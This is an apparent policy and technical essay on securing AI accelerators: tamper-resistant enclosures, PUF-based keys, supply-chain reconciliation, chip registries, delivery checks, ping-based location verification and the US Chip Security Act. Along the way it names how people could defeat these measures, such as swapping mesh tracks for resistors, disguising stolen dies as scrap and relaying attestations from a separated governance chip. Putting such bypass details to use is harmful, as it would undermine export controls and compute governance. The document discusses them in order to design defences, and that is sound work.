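An attacker can separate a governance chip from its accelerator on the way to the customer, even if the chip left its factory free of Trojans. If the two are separate parts, anyone who reaches the circuit board can cut the wires between them, attach probes or connect another component. Pairing the chip with the accelerator defeats only some of these attacks. A secure enclosure puts the accelerator, the governance chip and their connections behind one barrier that records or reacts to attempts to get in.

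An enclosure protects the hardware inside only after someone closes it. If a factory closes one around an accelerator with a false governance chip, the enclosure will protect the false chip just as well. It also does not stop a thief from taking the whole unit and attacking the enclosure without time pressure.

For decades, enclosures have protected small security processors, such as those banks use. They are still a proposal for AI accelerators, and O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has extensively tested existing tamper protections on chips this powerful.

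### Chip, board, tray or rack

The table uses Nvidia's NVL72 rack to compare four sizes of enclosure. The last column shows how many of each size an attacker would have to open to obtain the 2,048 accelerators that DeepSeek used for V3.

| Enclosure around | Accelerators inside | Earliest closing point | Enclosures to open for 2,048 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | Packaging | 2,048 |
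| Board | 2 | Board assembly | 1,024 |
| Tray | 4 | Server integration | 512 |
| Rack | 72 | Completion of the rack, perhaps in the data centre | 29 |

An enclosure around the package is sealed before the accelerator travels to the board manufacturer, but it can contain the governance chip only if that chip is in the same package. If the governance chip is on the board, the connection between the two chips is outside the enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne would encrypt the data sent between them. If the governance chip is on a network card, the smallest enclosure that holds both chips is a tray, which is sealed only after the bare accelerator has passed through the packaging plant, the board manufacturer and the freight companies between them.

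Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they depend less on the details of a particular accelerator. A designer could build one to the published dimensions of a standard server rack. However, they give an attacker more surface to search for flaws, and one successful attack gives access to more accelerators. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining sizes, since a tray-sized enclosure would make it harder to bring tools close to a chip-sized one inside it.

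### Seals

The simplest enclosure is a closed case with a seal that should be impossible to remove without leaving a mark. It needs no power, so it works in a warehouse as well as in a running server. Petrie and Aarne propose borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear materials. They acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

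Suppose an attacker can open and restore a seal without leaving a mark 99% of the time. With one seal per tray, obtaining 2,048 accelerators means opening 512 seals, and the chance of leaving no mark on any of them is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%. With one seal per rack, the attacker opens only 29 seals, and the chance rises to about 75%. The calculation assumes that an independent inspector later examines every seal closely. Cameras are also harder to provide in a lorry or freight warehouse than in a data centre.

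Electronic seals are not necessarily better than simpler ones. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's security engineering textbook, opens with a remark by Roger Johnston, a specialist in testing seals, that the more high-tech a security device is, the less careful thought has gone into its security. The remark is an aphorism rather than a measurement, but it is a reason to have outsiders attack a new seal before a treaty relies on it.

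### Meshes and radio waves

An enclosure that reacts to intrusion usually senses it with a mesh of fine conductive tracks that covers its whole surface. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes if a drill breaks a track.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes two commercial enclosures. The envelope around an IBM security processor has tracks that wind through four layers with no visible gaps, and those on the most sensitive layer are no more than 0.3 millimetres apart. The layout differs between devices, and hard resin fills the space around the envelope. Hewlett-Packard's Atalla module has a simpler mesh, with tracks one millimetre wide, inside two covers pressed firmly against the circuit board. Prying the covers apart releases the pressure and breaks several electrical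 contacts.

If the monitoring ever stops, an attacker could bypass a resistance mesh by measuring a track, connecting a resistor of the same value in its place and then cutting the track. Measuring capacitance, the ability of two nearby conductors to store charge, makes this harder because the values are tiny and nearby objects affect them.

Radio waves can be used to monitor the space inside an enclosure rather than its wall. A transmitter sends waves through the enclosure, and a receiver records how they reflect. Inserting a probe or moving a component changes the pattern. Petrie and Aarne point out that the prototype they cite was tested only with metallic probes, so its sensitivity to plastic or glass tools is less certain. In a server, the designer would also have to make the system distinguish tampering from the movement of the fans.

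### A key that depends on the casing

An enclosure can protect a secret without sensing anything while the power is off. A PUF enclosure derives a key from random variations in its own casing, so damage to the casing also damages the key.

Immler and colleagues built such a cover from an ordinary flexible circuit board, 14 centimetres square. Two layers of 16 copper electrodes, with tracks 0.1 millimetres wide, cross to form 256 small capacitors. Slight differences in the copper make each capacitor unique. A circuit under the cover compares neighbouring capacitors, which cancels variations that affect the whole cover and leaves 128 readings.

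Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, describe how such readings can protect a key. The factory first enrols the device:

1. After someone closes the cover, the circuit inside takes the readings.
2. The device generates a random key and adds redundant digits to it, so that it can later correct errors.
3. It combines the result with the readings and stores the combination, called helper data.
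4. It encrypts its sensitive data with the key and erases the key.

In a small example, the key is 10 and the device repeats each digit three times, giving 111000. It compares this with the readings, 101100, and writes 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match. The result, 010100, is the helper data. Someone who copies the helper data without knowing the readings cannot tell what the key is.

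When the device next starts, a change in temperature has altered one reading, so it measures 101110. Combining this with the helper data in the same way gives 111010. Most of the first three digits are 1 and most of the last three are 0, so the device recovers the key 10. If someone has drilled through the cover and changed the readings to 010010, the result is 000110. The device then obtains the wrong key, 01, and cannot decrypt its data.

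Sensors check the cover's tracks for breaks and short circuits before the cover tries to recover the key. Once the device is running, they monitor the cover and erase the decrypted data if they detect an attack.

#### Drilling and temperature

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers and drilled into several. They expect a hole 0.3 millimetres wide to change at least 23 of the 128 readings, enough to destroy about 80 bits of the secret. In one test 47 readings changed, and in another all but one did. The team had to switch off the check for broken tracks to take these measurements. The experiments did not cover every attack. Garb and colleagues think a laser could make holes a few tens of micrometres wide, but they expect the thickness of the casing and the width of probing needles to make such holes difficult to use.

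Guessing 80 missing bits could take up to 1.2 × 10²⁴ tries. But an attacker might need far fewer, because error correction that compensates for heat may also repair some of the damage from drilling. Garb and colleagues used the earlier measurements to compare the two effects. Heating a cover from 20 °C to 60 °C moved most readings by up to 700 points and some by up to 1,500, on a scale where 500 points separate one digit of the secret from the next. Drilling increased the spread of the readings almost four times as much as heating did.

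Garb and colleagues used this difference to design a code that corrects the effects of temperature but leaves an attacker who drills one hole with too many errors to correct. In simulations, it gave 100 bits of security from a 306-bit secret. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, calculate what any such code could achieve. In a practical scenario with three bits per reading, 128 bits of security would require at least 459 readings. They show that 1,400 would be enough against one kind of attacker whose drilling destroys 18% of the readings, the same share as 23 out of 128. The existing covers have only 128 readings, though they extract more than three bits from each. The comparison is therefore rough, but it suggests that a stronger cover would need a larger or finer mesh.

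An enclosure must also recover its key reliably. Maringer and Hiller give target failure rates of one in a million or one in a billion key recoveries. If 16,000 accelerators each had such an enclosure and restarted daily, the one-in-a-million rate would produce a false failure about every two months, and the one-in-a-billion rate about every 170 years. A device designed to disable itself permanently after a single wrong key would need the lower rate, or to be allowed another attempt.

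#### What the lost key has to protect

Losing the key does not disable an accelerator that works without its governance chip, because a thief can break the enclosure, discard the chip and keep the rest. For the loss to disable the accelerator, the key would have to protect something the accelerator cannot replace, such as the private key that the governance chip uses for pairing. Without that private key, the governance chip could no longer answer its accelerator, and an accelerator with its own lock would stay locked.

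A governance scheme also has to control enrolment. Garb and colleagues count it as an advantage that a device can choose a new random key and enrol again, for example after transport. That suits owners protecting their own secrets, but it could let an interceptor replace a damaged cover on a governed device and enrol the new one. The device should therefore accept another enrolment only with a signed order from the pairing authority. If the damage had already destroyed the governance chip's private key, the order would be useless and the factory would have to replace the key.

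### Power during shipment

An active sensor needs electricity even while the server is switched off, such as on an aircraft or during months in a warehouse. Commercial security modules use a battery, which has to power the monitoring from the time the factory switches it on until the end of the device's life. According to Immler and colleagues, heat, cold and vibration in transit often exceed what the device is designed for and make false alarms more likely. The IBM module's operating range is only 10 °C to 35 °C. Manufacturers therefore typically send such modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs.

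Batteries also limit how sensitive the sensors can be. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) argues that a circuit designed to use very little power cannot measure an enclosure precisely. It therefore recommends more work on PUF enclosures, but acknowledges that battery-powered ones can react instantly.

The shipping container could instead supply the power, as refrigerated containers do for their cooling units. Each enclosure would still need a small battery for when workers move servers between vehicles and warehouses. O'Gara and colleagues suggest two layers of batteries. If someone removed the large outer battery, the small inner one would trigger the tamper response after a delay long enough for legitimate maintenance.

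If every source of power fails, a fail-safe design treats the failure as an attack. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* gives the example of a self-destruct charge that ignites when the circuit holding it back loses power. This would prevent an interceptor from waiting for the battery to die, but it could also destroy an honest customer's hardware if the shipment were stuck in customs. Servers packed on the same day have batteries of the same age, so a long delay might destroy the whole shipment within a few days.

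| Method | Protection while the server is off | When the power runs out | Likely cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | Records an opening | No effect | Rough handling |
| Battery | Detects an opening and erases keys | The keys disappear and monitoring stops | Cold, heat, vibration or a flat battery |
| Powered container | The same, possibly with more sensitive sensors | The backup battery takes over | A failed transfer between supplies |
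| Fail-safe destruction | Detects an opening and disables the accelerator | The accelerator destroys itself | Any long loss of power |
| PUF enclosure | Loses its key if the casing is damaged | No effect | Unusual temperature or ageing at the next start |

Suppose a customer orders 16,000 accelerators in 4,000 sealed trays, and one tray in 1,000 has a false alarm in transit. If the alarm erased the keys in those four trays, the manufacturer could inspect the trays and install new keys. If it destroyed the accelerators, the customer would lose 16, or 160 at a false-alarm rate of one in 100. A saboteur could cause the same damage by chilling a container without opening it.

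If an accelerator cannot run without its keys, erasing them seems a better response to tampering in transit than destroying the hardware. If a retrofitted accelerator has no lock of its own, erasing the governance chip's keys would leave a thief with a working machine. Its protection would therefore have to include destruction, even though a false alarm could then destroy the hardware unnecessarily.

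### Erasing keys and disabling accelerators

The choice of response also depends on the adversary. A seal or a missing "all OK" signal may be enough to deter a covert adversary. Erasing keys defeats someone who wants to steal a model or sign false attestations, whether or not they mind being noticed. It does not stop an overt adversary who only wants computing power, unless the accelerator needs the keys to run. To stop this adversary, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before they can disconnect the tamper-response mechanism.

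Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable an accelerator when a tamper alarm goes off. One uses large capacitors to send a destructive voltage through the chip. This would be fairly easy to retrofit because it requires no change to the die, but the capacitors they describe charge during normal operation, so a server in transit would need another supply to keep them charged. Another spreads thousands or millions of antifuses through the die and makes the accelerator depend on their settings, many of which the alarm would permanently change. This would be harder to reverse, but only the accelerator's designer could add it, and it would also need power in transit.

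The third method uses nanothermite, a mixture of fine reactive particles that burns at high temperature. A small electrical pulse would be enough to ignite a thin layer on the chip, and a battery-powered enclosure could supply that pulse in transit. Petrie and Aarne call this approach more experimental, and freight companies might object to carrying thousands of servers that contain nanothermite.

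Petrie and Aarne estimate that recovering a PUF key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can react in about a millisecond. A running device with a PUF enclosure therefore still needs active sensors. When the device is off, it holds no decrypted data to steal, so a slow check at the next start is less of a problem.

### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for modules that store and use cryptographic keys. At level 4, the highest, a module must detect attempts to penetrate its enclosure and respond by erasing its keys. It must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages. Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although someone had broken an older IBM device.

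A higher certification level does not necessarily mean a stronger casing. HP sold its Atalla module in level 3 and level 4 versions, and the only difference that Immler and colleagues could identify was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a set temperature range. Both versions had a mesh with one-millimetre tracks, more than three times as wide as the holes that the PUF cover can detect. The temperature protection blocks attacks that use extreme cold or heat, but it also makes a false alarm in a cold aircraft hold more likely.

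Level 4 is meant to protect the keys inside a module, so a module that erases them has served its purpose even if the rest of the hardware still works. A standard for accelerator governance would need to test whether an attacker could still use the accelerators for computing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending levels 3 and 4 with requirements for high-performance chips. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for an accelerator's processing cores and memory, where data is unencrypted, but their draft sets a FIPS 140 level only for the devices that encrypt network traffic.

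### Removing the heat

Security modules produce little heat compared with AI accelerators. Nvidia's B200 can release 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to pass through the enclosure.

The enclosure could pass between the chip and its cooling plate, but Petrie and Aarne warn that this layer would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The cover that Immler and colleagues built is 0.243 millimetres thick, and a little over half of that is plastic and adhesive, which conduct heat poorly. If 1,200 watts passed evenly through 1,600 square millimetres of the cover (about the area of two large dies), and the plastic and adhesive had a typical heat conductivity for plastic of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, one side would have to be almost 500 °C hotter than the other, and the chip would fail long before that.

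A mesh of this kind would therefore also have to surround the cooling plate, so the coolant would have to enter the enclosure. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam. Air could pass through the foam, but a tool would have no straight path through it, and a radio sensor could detect a change in its shape.

Liquid cooling needs smaller openings than air cooling. The four chips in an NVL72 tray would produce 4.8 kilowatts of heat, and about seven litres of water a minute could carry it away while warming by 10 °C. The pipes could pass through a similar protective layer. Alternatively, liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no pipe would run from the outside to the chips.

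Heat also affects a PUF enclosure's readings. Immler and colleagues tested their cover between −20 °C and 60 °C. A server that restarts after hours of heavy work might be hotter than 60 °C inside, and would have to recover its key at an untested temperature.

### Repairs inside a sealed enclosure

If nobody may open an enclosure, a small fault inside it means losing everything it contains. Petrie and Aarne would still prefer not to allow reopening, because attackers could target any legitimate way of opening the enclosure.

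Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, which gives a rough idea of the burden, although the data are from 2024 and newer racks may fail at a different rate. Software faults and planned maintenance caused some of the interruptions, and others involved parts that an enclosure might not contain. If a third had required work inside an enclosure, each of the 16,000 accelerators would have needed it about 0.066 times a year. At that rate, a sealed tray of four would need repair about once every four years, and a sealed rack of 72 almost five times a year.

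The rack could carry spare accelerators instead, as solid-state drives carry spare memory. If each fault disabled one accelerator, about 17 of the 72 would fail within four years. The owner would have to buy the spares at the start, and a failed pump or switch could still stop the whole rack. Petrie and Aarne expect spares to work better in an NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where data passes from one chip to the next and a dead chip blocks a route.

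Sealed trays seem a reasonable compromise. The operator could remove a faulty tray without opening it and send it to an authorised repair centre, which would open it, replace the broken part and pair the components again. The tray's other three accelerators would be out of use until it returned, so the operator would need spare trays. Each repair would also add two journeys on which the enclosure had to protect the hardware, and on the first, the tray's sensors or battery might already have failed.

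## Chip registries, custody records and checks on arrival

A sealed enclosure protects only the accelerators inside it. If someone takes 2,000 accelerators before the factory seals or registers them, inspectors could examine every accelerator delivered to customers and find nothing wrong. To discover the loss, they have to compare the number of accelerators on record with the number the factory could have made.

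### Counting from the wafer to the registry

This comparison, called a reconciliation, follows the count through each stage of production. Everything that enters a stage must move on to the next or end up as scrap. The table gives an invented example in which a factory makes a million working accelerators, with one die in each and 60 dies on a wafer.

| Stage | Came in | Moved on | Recorded as scrap | Unexplained |
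|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | 25,000 wafers | 24,500 wafers | 500 wafers | 0 |
| Wafer test | 1,470,000 dies | 1,050,000 dies | 420,000 dies | 0 |
| Packaging and final test | 1,050,000 dies | 1,000,000 accelerators | 50,000 packages | 0 |
| Registration | 1,000,000 accelerators | 990,000 accelerators | 0 | 10,000 |

A loss of 1% from a million accelerators would be 10,000, the number that the secret project in Petrie's off-switch paper aims to unlock and almost five times the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3. Inspectors might mistake a 1% loss for a clerical error. To notice a loss of 2,048, they would have to investigate any discrepancy of about 0.2% or more.

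A careful thief would report the stolen dies as scrap. Suppose a dishonest tester takes 10,000 good dies and reports 430,000 failures at the wafer test instead of 420,000. The reported pass rate falls from 71.4% to 70.7%, which could easily be normal variation, and every row of the table still balances.

Inspectors therefore have to count the scrap itself. If the bins contain 420,000 dies and the records list 430,000, the theft is obvious. The tester could hide it by adding 10,000 worthless pieces of silicon, which would be about 2.3% of the scrap. Inspectors who could recognise these pieces would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of about 130. The factory should then crush the scrap in front of the inspectors, so that nobody can present the same dies twice.

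The factory might also process wafers that it never records. With the yields in the table, 10,000 accelerators would take only 250 extra wafers. The factory's own books would balance, so inspectors would need evidence from other companies, such as the memory manufacturer's sales records. If each accelerator has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, 10,000 unrecorded accelerators would need 80,000 stacks. Hiding those stacks would take accomplices at both companies, which a state that controlled both could arrange but a corrupt factory manager probably couldn't.

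Chip companies sometimes had employees watch a production run at the factory, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This was expensive and open to abuse, and it is hard to do for millions of individual chips.

Companies would also have to agree on what they are counting. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) reports Areno as saying that the industry has no standard description of the stages in a chip's supply chain. Areno also said that Intel's own teams had approached threat modelling so differently that they struggled to exchange information. If a test company counts dies when they leave its building and a packaging company counts them after inspecting them, their totals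 will differ even when nobody has stolen anything.

Factories already track wafers and yields for their own purposes. A reconciliation of accelerators that outside inspectors could check is still a proposal.

### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a similar calculation to detect missing nuclear material. Inspectors add a plant's receipts to its opening stock, then subtract its shipments and its closing stock. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 40 and has 108 left, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for.

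The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year and measures them to within 1% could therefore miss 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. Accelerators are easier to count because they come in whole units, so in principle there is no measurement error.

Scrap is the harder part to account for at a chip factory. A nuclear inspector can measure how much plutonium a barrel of waste contains, but a rejected die looks the same whether or not it works, and the factory's yield normally varies from week to week. Inspectors would have to retest some of the rejected dies, and each die would need an identity from the wafer test onwards so that nobody could swap good dies for bad ones later.

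The IAEA also aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because converting it into a weapon would not take much longer. DeepSeek's training run took 56 days, so a factory that reconciled its accounts monthly could discover a theft before the thief finished a run of that size, while one that did so annually could discover it many months too late.

Finding the missing accelerators is a separate problem. Ansari describes how electricity monitoring and infrared images could help locate undeclared data centres. Ten thousand accelerators that use 1,200 watts each would draw 12 megawatts before cooling, and 2,048 would draw about 2.5 megawatts, as many ordinary factories and data centres do. Power use alone also does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would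 raise a false alarm.

### Registries and custody records

A registry is a central list of accelerators and their owners. To help against interception, it should begin at the wafer test, with an identity and a public key for every working die. Later entries would record the package, the governance chip, the server, each change of owner or location, every repair and the eventual scrapping. A registry that begins with the first sale would miss anything that disappears earlier, when an accelerator is most likely to have no governance chip.

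Custody records connect these entries. Whenever accelerators change hands, the sender and recipient sign the same list. If a freight company signs for 500 accelerators and the server manufacturer signs for 480, investigators know where to look for the missing 20. The signatures do not help if the two companies collude, so inspectors would still have to count some shipments themselves.

Some manufacturers already collect part of this information. Rekhi and colleagues describe Intel's Transparent Supply Chain, which aims to give customers data on the origin and integrity of components. This serves buyers who want genuine parts, but a regulator would also need to know what happened to parts that never reached the buyer, and would have to combine the records of every company in the chain to find out.

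### A delivery check in five steps

When a sealed tray containing an accelerator and a governance chip arrives at a data centre, someone other than the buyer should inspect it, because the buyer may have arranged any tampering. The inspector should also get the factory's record directly from the registry, since an interceptor could replace any paperwork that travelled with the tray.

1. The inspector compares the seals with photographs taken at the factory. Undamaged seals suggest that nobody has opened the tray since, but they do not show what was inside when someone closed it.
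2. The inspector reads the serial numbers on the tray and, where possible, on its boards. This quickly exposes a missing or misdirected tray. It does not expose a dummy with a genuine label, which is why the defendants in the 2026 server-smuggling case allegedly moved labels with a hair dryer.
3. The inspector switches the tray on and compares its components with a signed list from the server manufacturer. A substitute that reports a copied serial number can pass this check unless the component also has to prove its identity with a private key.
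4. The inspector sends new nonces to A17 and G52, and each returns a signed attestation that names the other as its partner. A false governance chip fails here. A genuine one that is somewhere else may pass if an interceptor forwards the messages and the inspector does not measure the delay.
5. The inspector compares the keys, the pairing and the firmware measurements with the factory record. A chip with a genuine certificate but the wrong history fails. If someone at the factory entered false information, the comparison will confirm it.

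The signed list in the third step has a standard format, the Trusted Computing Group's platform certificate, which some manufacturers already supply with computers. It gives the maker, model and serial number of each component and ties the list to a certified key in the computer's security chip. If a technician changes a part, the manufacturer can issue a supplementary certificate. A governance card fitted after the server leaves the factory would need one too, because otherwise a server without the card would still match the original certificate.

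NIST's guidance on validating the integrity of computing devices demonstrates such checks on commercial laptops and servers, both on arrival and during use. Repeating the check matters more for a governance chip than for most components, because an ordinary buyer has no reason to remove a genuine part after inspecting it, but an owner who wants unrestricted accelerators could remove the chip after the inspector has left.

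At ten minutes a tray, checking a delivery of 16,000 accelerators in 4,000 trays would take almost 670 hours, or about four weeks for four inspectors each working 40 hours a week. Software could do the last three steps on thousands of trays at once. The inspectors could then examine the seals on a random sample and on any tray that failed the electronic checks.

A tray can pass all five steps and still contain a hardware Trojan, or a passive connection that no component reports. The check also does not detect accelerators that never arrived, unless the inspector compares the number of trays received with the number that left the factory.

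### Locating accelerators by signal delay

Custody records end when the accelerator enters service, but its owner can still move it. Ansari notes that current export controls, for example, rely on regulators being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by the research centre CSET, cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be about 220 times as many accelerators as DeepSeek used for V3. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of CSET's report on the subject, says that prosecutions and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the total. Epoch AI and CNAS built statistical models on those cases to estimate the total, but nobody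 knows what share of the smuggling remains hidden. The true total is twice the detected one if half is hidden, and ten times as large if 90% is.

These estimates of diversion suggest that an interceptor could find enough accelerators for a serious training run through existing smuggling networks. They do not show how many accelerators would lose a governance chip if they had one.

Ping-based location verification would time an accelerator's replies, much like the time limit that could reveal a distant governance chip, but over hundreds of kilometres. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a nonce and receives the accelerator's signed reply 4 milliseconds later. Light in optical fibre travels about 800 kilometres in that time, there and back, so the accelerator is at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds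 over fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious inspector would set the distance limit at 600 kilometres.

The owner can delay a device's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the device is nearby, while a slow one could mean that the device is in another country or that the network is congested. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the US policy institute IAPS, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export controls. It recommends combining the method with a central chip registry, so that the regulator would know where each accelerator should be.

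#### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by video, inspections by mail, inventory software and automatic location methods, which include GPS and ping-based verification. It assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria.

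The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification. This is a strong result if the simulated range includes the real conditions, but it depends on a model of how smugglers behave, and nobody has yet used such a system against real smugglers. Feldgoise also says that ping-based verification has serious limitations and recommends supplementing it with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious cases.

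#### What the delay cannot reveal

An accelerator that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply. It may be in a warehouse, broken, or running in a secret data centre with no internet connection. If 1% of a million exported accelerators were silent in a given month, the regulator would have 10,000 cases to investigate. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, to need ten more employees under a US bill on chip tracking. Even if all ten worked only on these cases, each would have 1,000. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as already extremely constrained.

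The method also locates whatever has the device's private key. If that key is in the governance chip, an interceptor can leave the governance chip in Singapore, where it will respond on time, and send the accelerator elsewhere. The key therefore has to be on the accelerator's own die and impossible to copy.

Even a perfect location check would not detect that an accelerator had lost its governance chip if the accelerator had not moved, because the accelerator would sign the nonce as quickly as before. To detect the separation, the inspector would have to require a reply that both chips helped to produce, as in the fourth step of the delivery check.

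### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks compulsory for accelerators exported from the United States. Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), by 42 votes to 0 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

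According to *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's assessment of that version of the bill, exporters might have to use on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. Companies that make, sell or transfer the chips would also have to supply information on request. Ten additional BIS employees would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031, far less than the alleged $510 million of servers in a single smuggling case.

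In June 2026 Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre accelerators. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether an accelerator has gone illegally to a country of concern.

The June amendment is weaker than the March version in at least one respect. It says that the final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks and tampering, whereas the March text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), says that the rule "includes" one.

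By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push in November to put stricter controls into the bill, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China.

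In early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman's approval was the last one needed and that the three bills had changed little. The Act was likely to become law, but Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it.

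#### Deadlines

If the Act took effect at the end of 2026 with the June deadlines, the basic mechanisms would be compulsory by the end of 2027. The Commerce Department would then have until the end of 2028 to study stronger ones, and could take until the end of 2030 to require them.

The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic mechanisms. The House Rules Committee's marked-up *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) shows this extended to one year. Rehman considers the new deadlines far too long, given the speed of AI development, but a year is realistic for the simpler options. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of checks that governments could put in place in about that time.

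### Diversion and separation under the Act

The Act is meant to detect diversion. It might also detect separation, depending on which mechanism the Commerce Department chose and on details that the June text leaves open.

| Permitted mechanism | Would it detect diversion? | Would it detect separation? |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | Yes, if the auditors authenticate the accelerators they count | Only if they also check each governance chip |
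| Periodic attestations by a reliable company that controls the accelerators | Yes, if the company is honest and its records are sound | Only if the statement covers the governance chips |
| Ping-based location verification | Yes, for accelerators that are switched on and connected | No, because an accelerator can answer without its governance chip |
| Other mechanisms approved by the Commerce Department | Yes, since this is a condition of approval | Possibly, if the mechanism checks the pairing |

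The attestations in the table are statements by companies, although elsewhere the word means signed messages from chips. The company must have continuous control of the accelerators, including their repair and disposal. This requirement would at least address owners who write off working accelerators as scrap.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. An owner who knew the date could move illicit equipment off the site beforehand, or reinstall governance cards the day before the audit and remove them the day after.

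The rule on reporting tampering may not help either. It covers attempts to disable or deceive a chip security mechanism. If the approved mechanism were a location check, removing a separate governance chip would leave that mechanism intact, so nobody would have a clear duty to report the removal.

The later study might go further, because it would cover ways to prevent people from tampering with accelerators or using them without authorisation. An earlier version, the marked-up draft of July 2025, came closer to the purpose of governance chips. It included two subjects for study that are not in Huizenga's amendment, namely verifying an accelerator's workload and changing how illicitly acquired accelerators function.

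The amendment also states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require anything that may hinder an accelerator's function, such as a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. A lock that stops an accelerator from working without its governance chip would hinder its function by design, so the Act would not require it, even though it is the most important defence against separation.

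The mechanisms would not cover the start of the supply chain either, because the amendment exempts factories that do not also design the accelerator, such as TSMC when it manufactures for Nvidia. It also exempts accelerators that remain in the United States.

The amendment lets the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported accelerator's location and user, and require companies involved in manufacturing to supply the information. Officials might use this power to collect production and scrap figures, although the text does not mention reconciliation and a company could argue that the record does not need such figures. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. A record of exports alone would still omit any accelerator stolen from the factory.

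### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congressman Bill Foster, however, says Nvidia told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

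The company's decision to require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software is better evidence. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits. A supplier is unlikely to require customers to use software that does not work at all. But its use by honest customers would not show that it can withstand an owner who tries to deceive it.

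Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale and that a location means little without context. An accelerator in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers, or it might be controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The objection about scale is weaker against the June text, which doesn't require real-time tracking and accepts periodic audits. The point about context is correct, and it applies equally to separation, because the right address doesn't show who is using the accelerator or what restrains it.

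Other critics fear that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, compares the bill with the strict export rules that Congress imposed on satellites in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. According to the column, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

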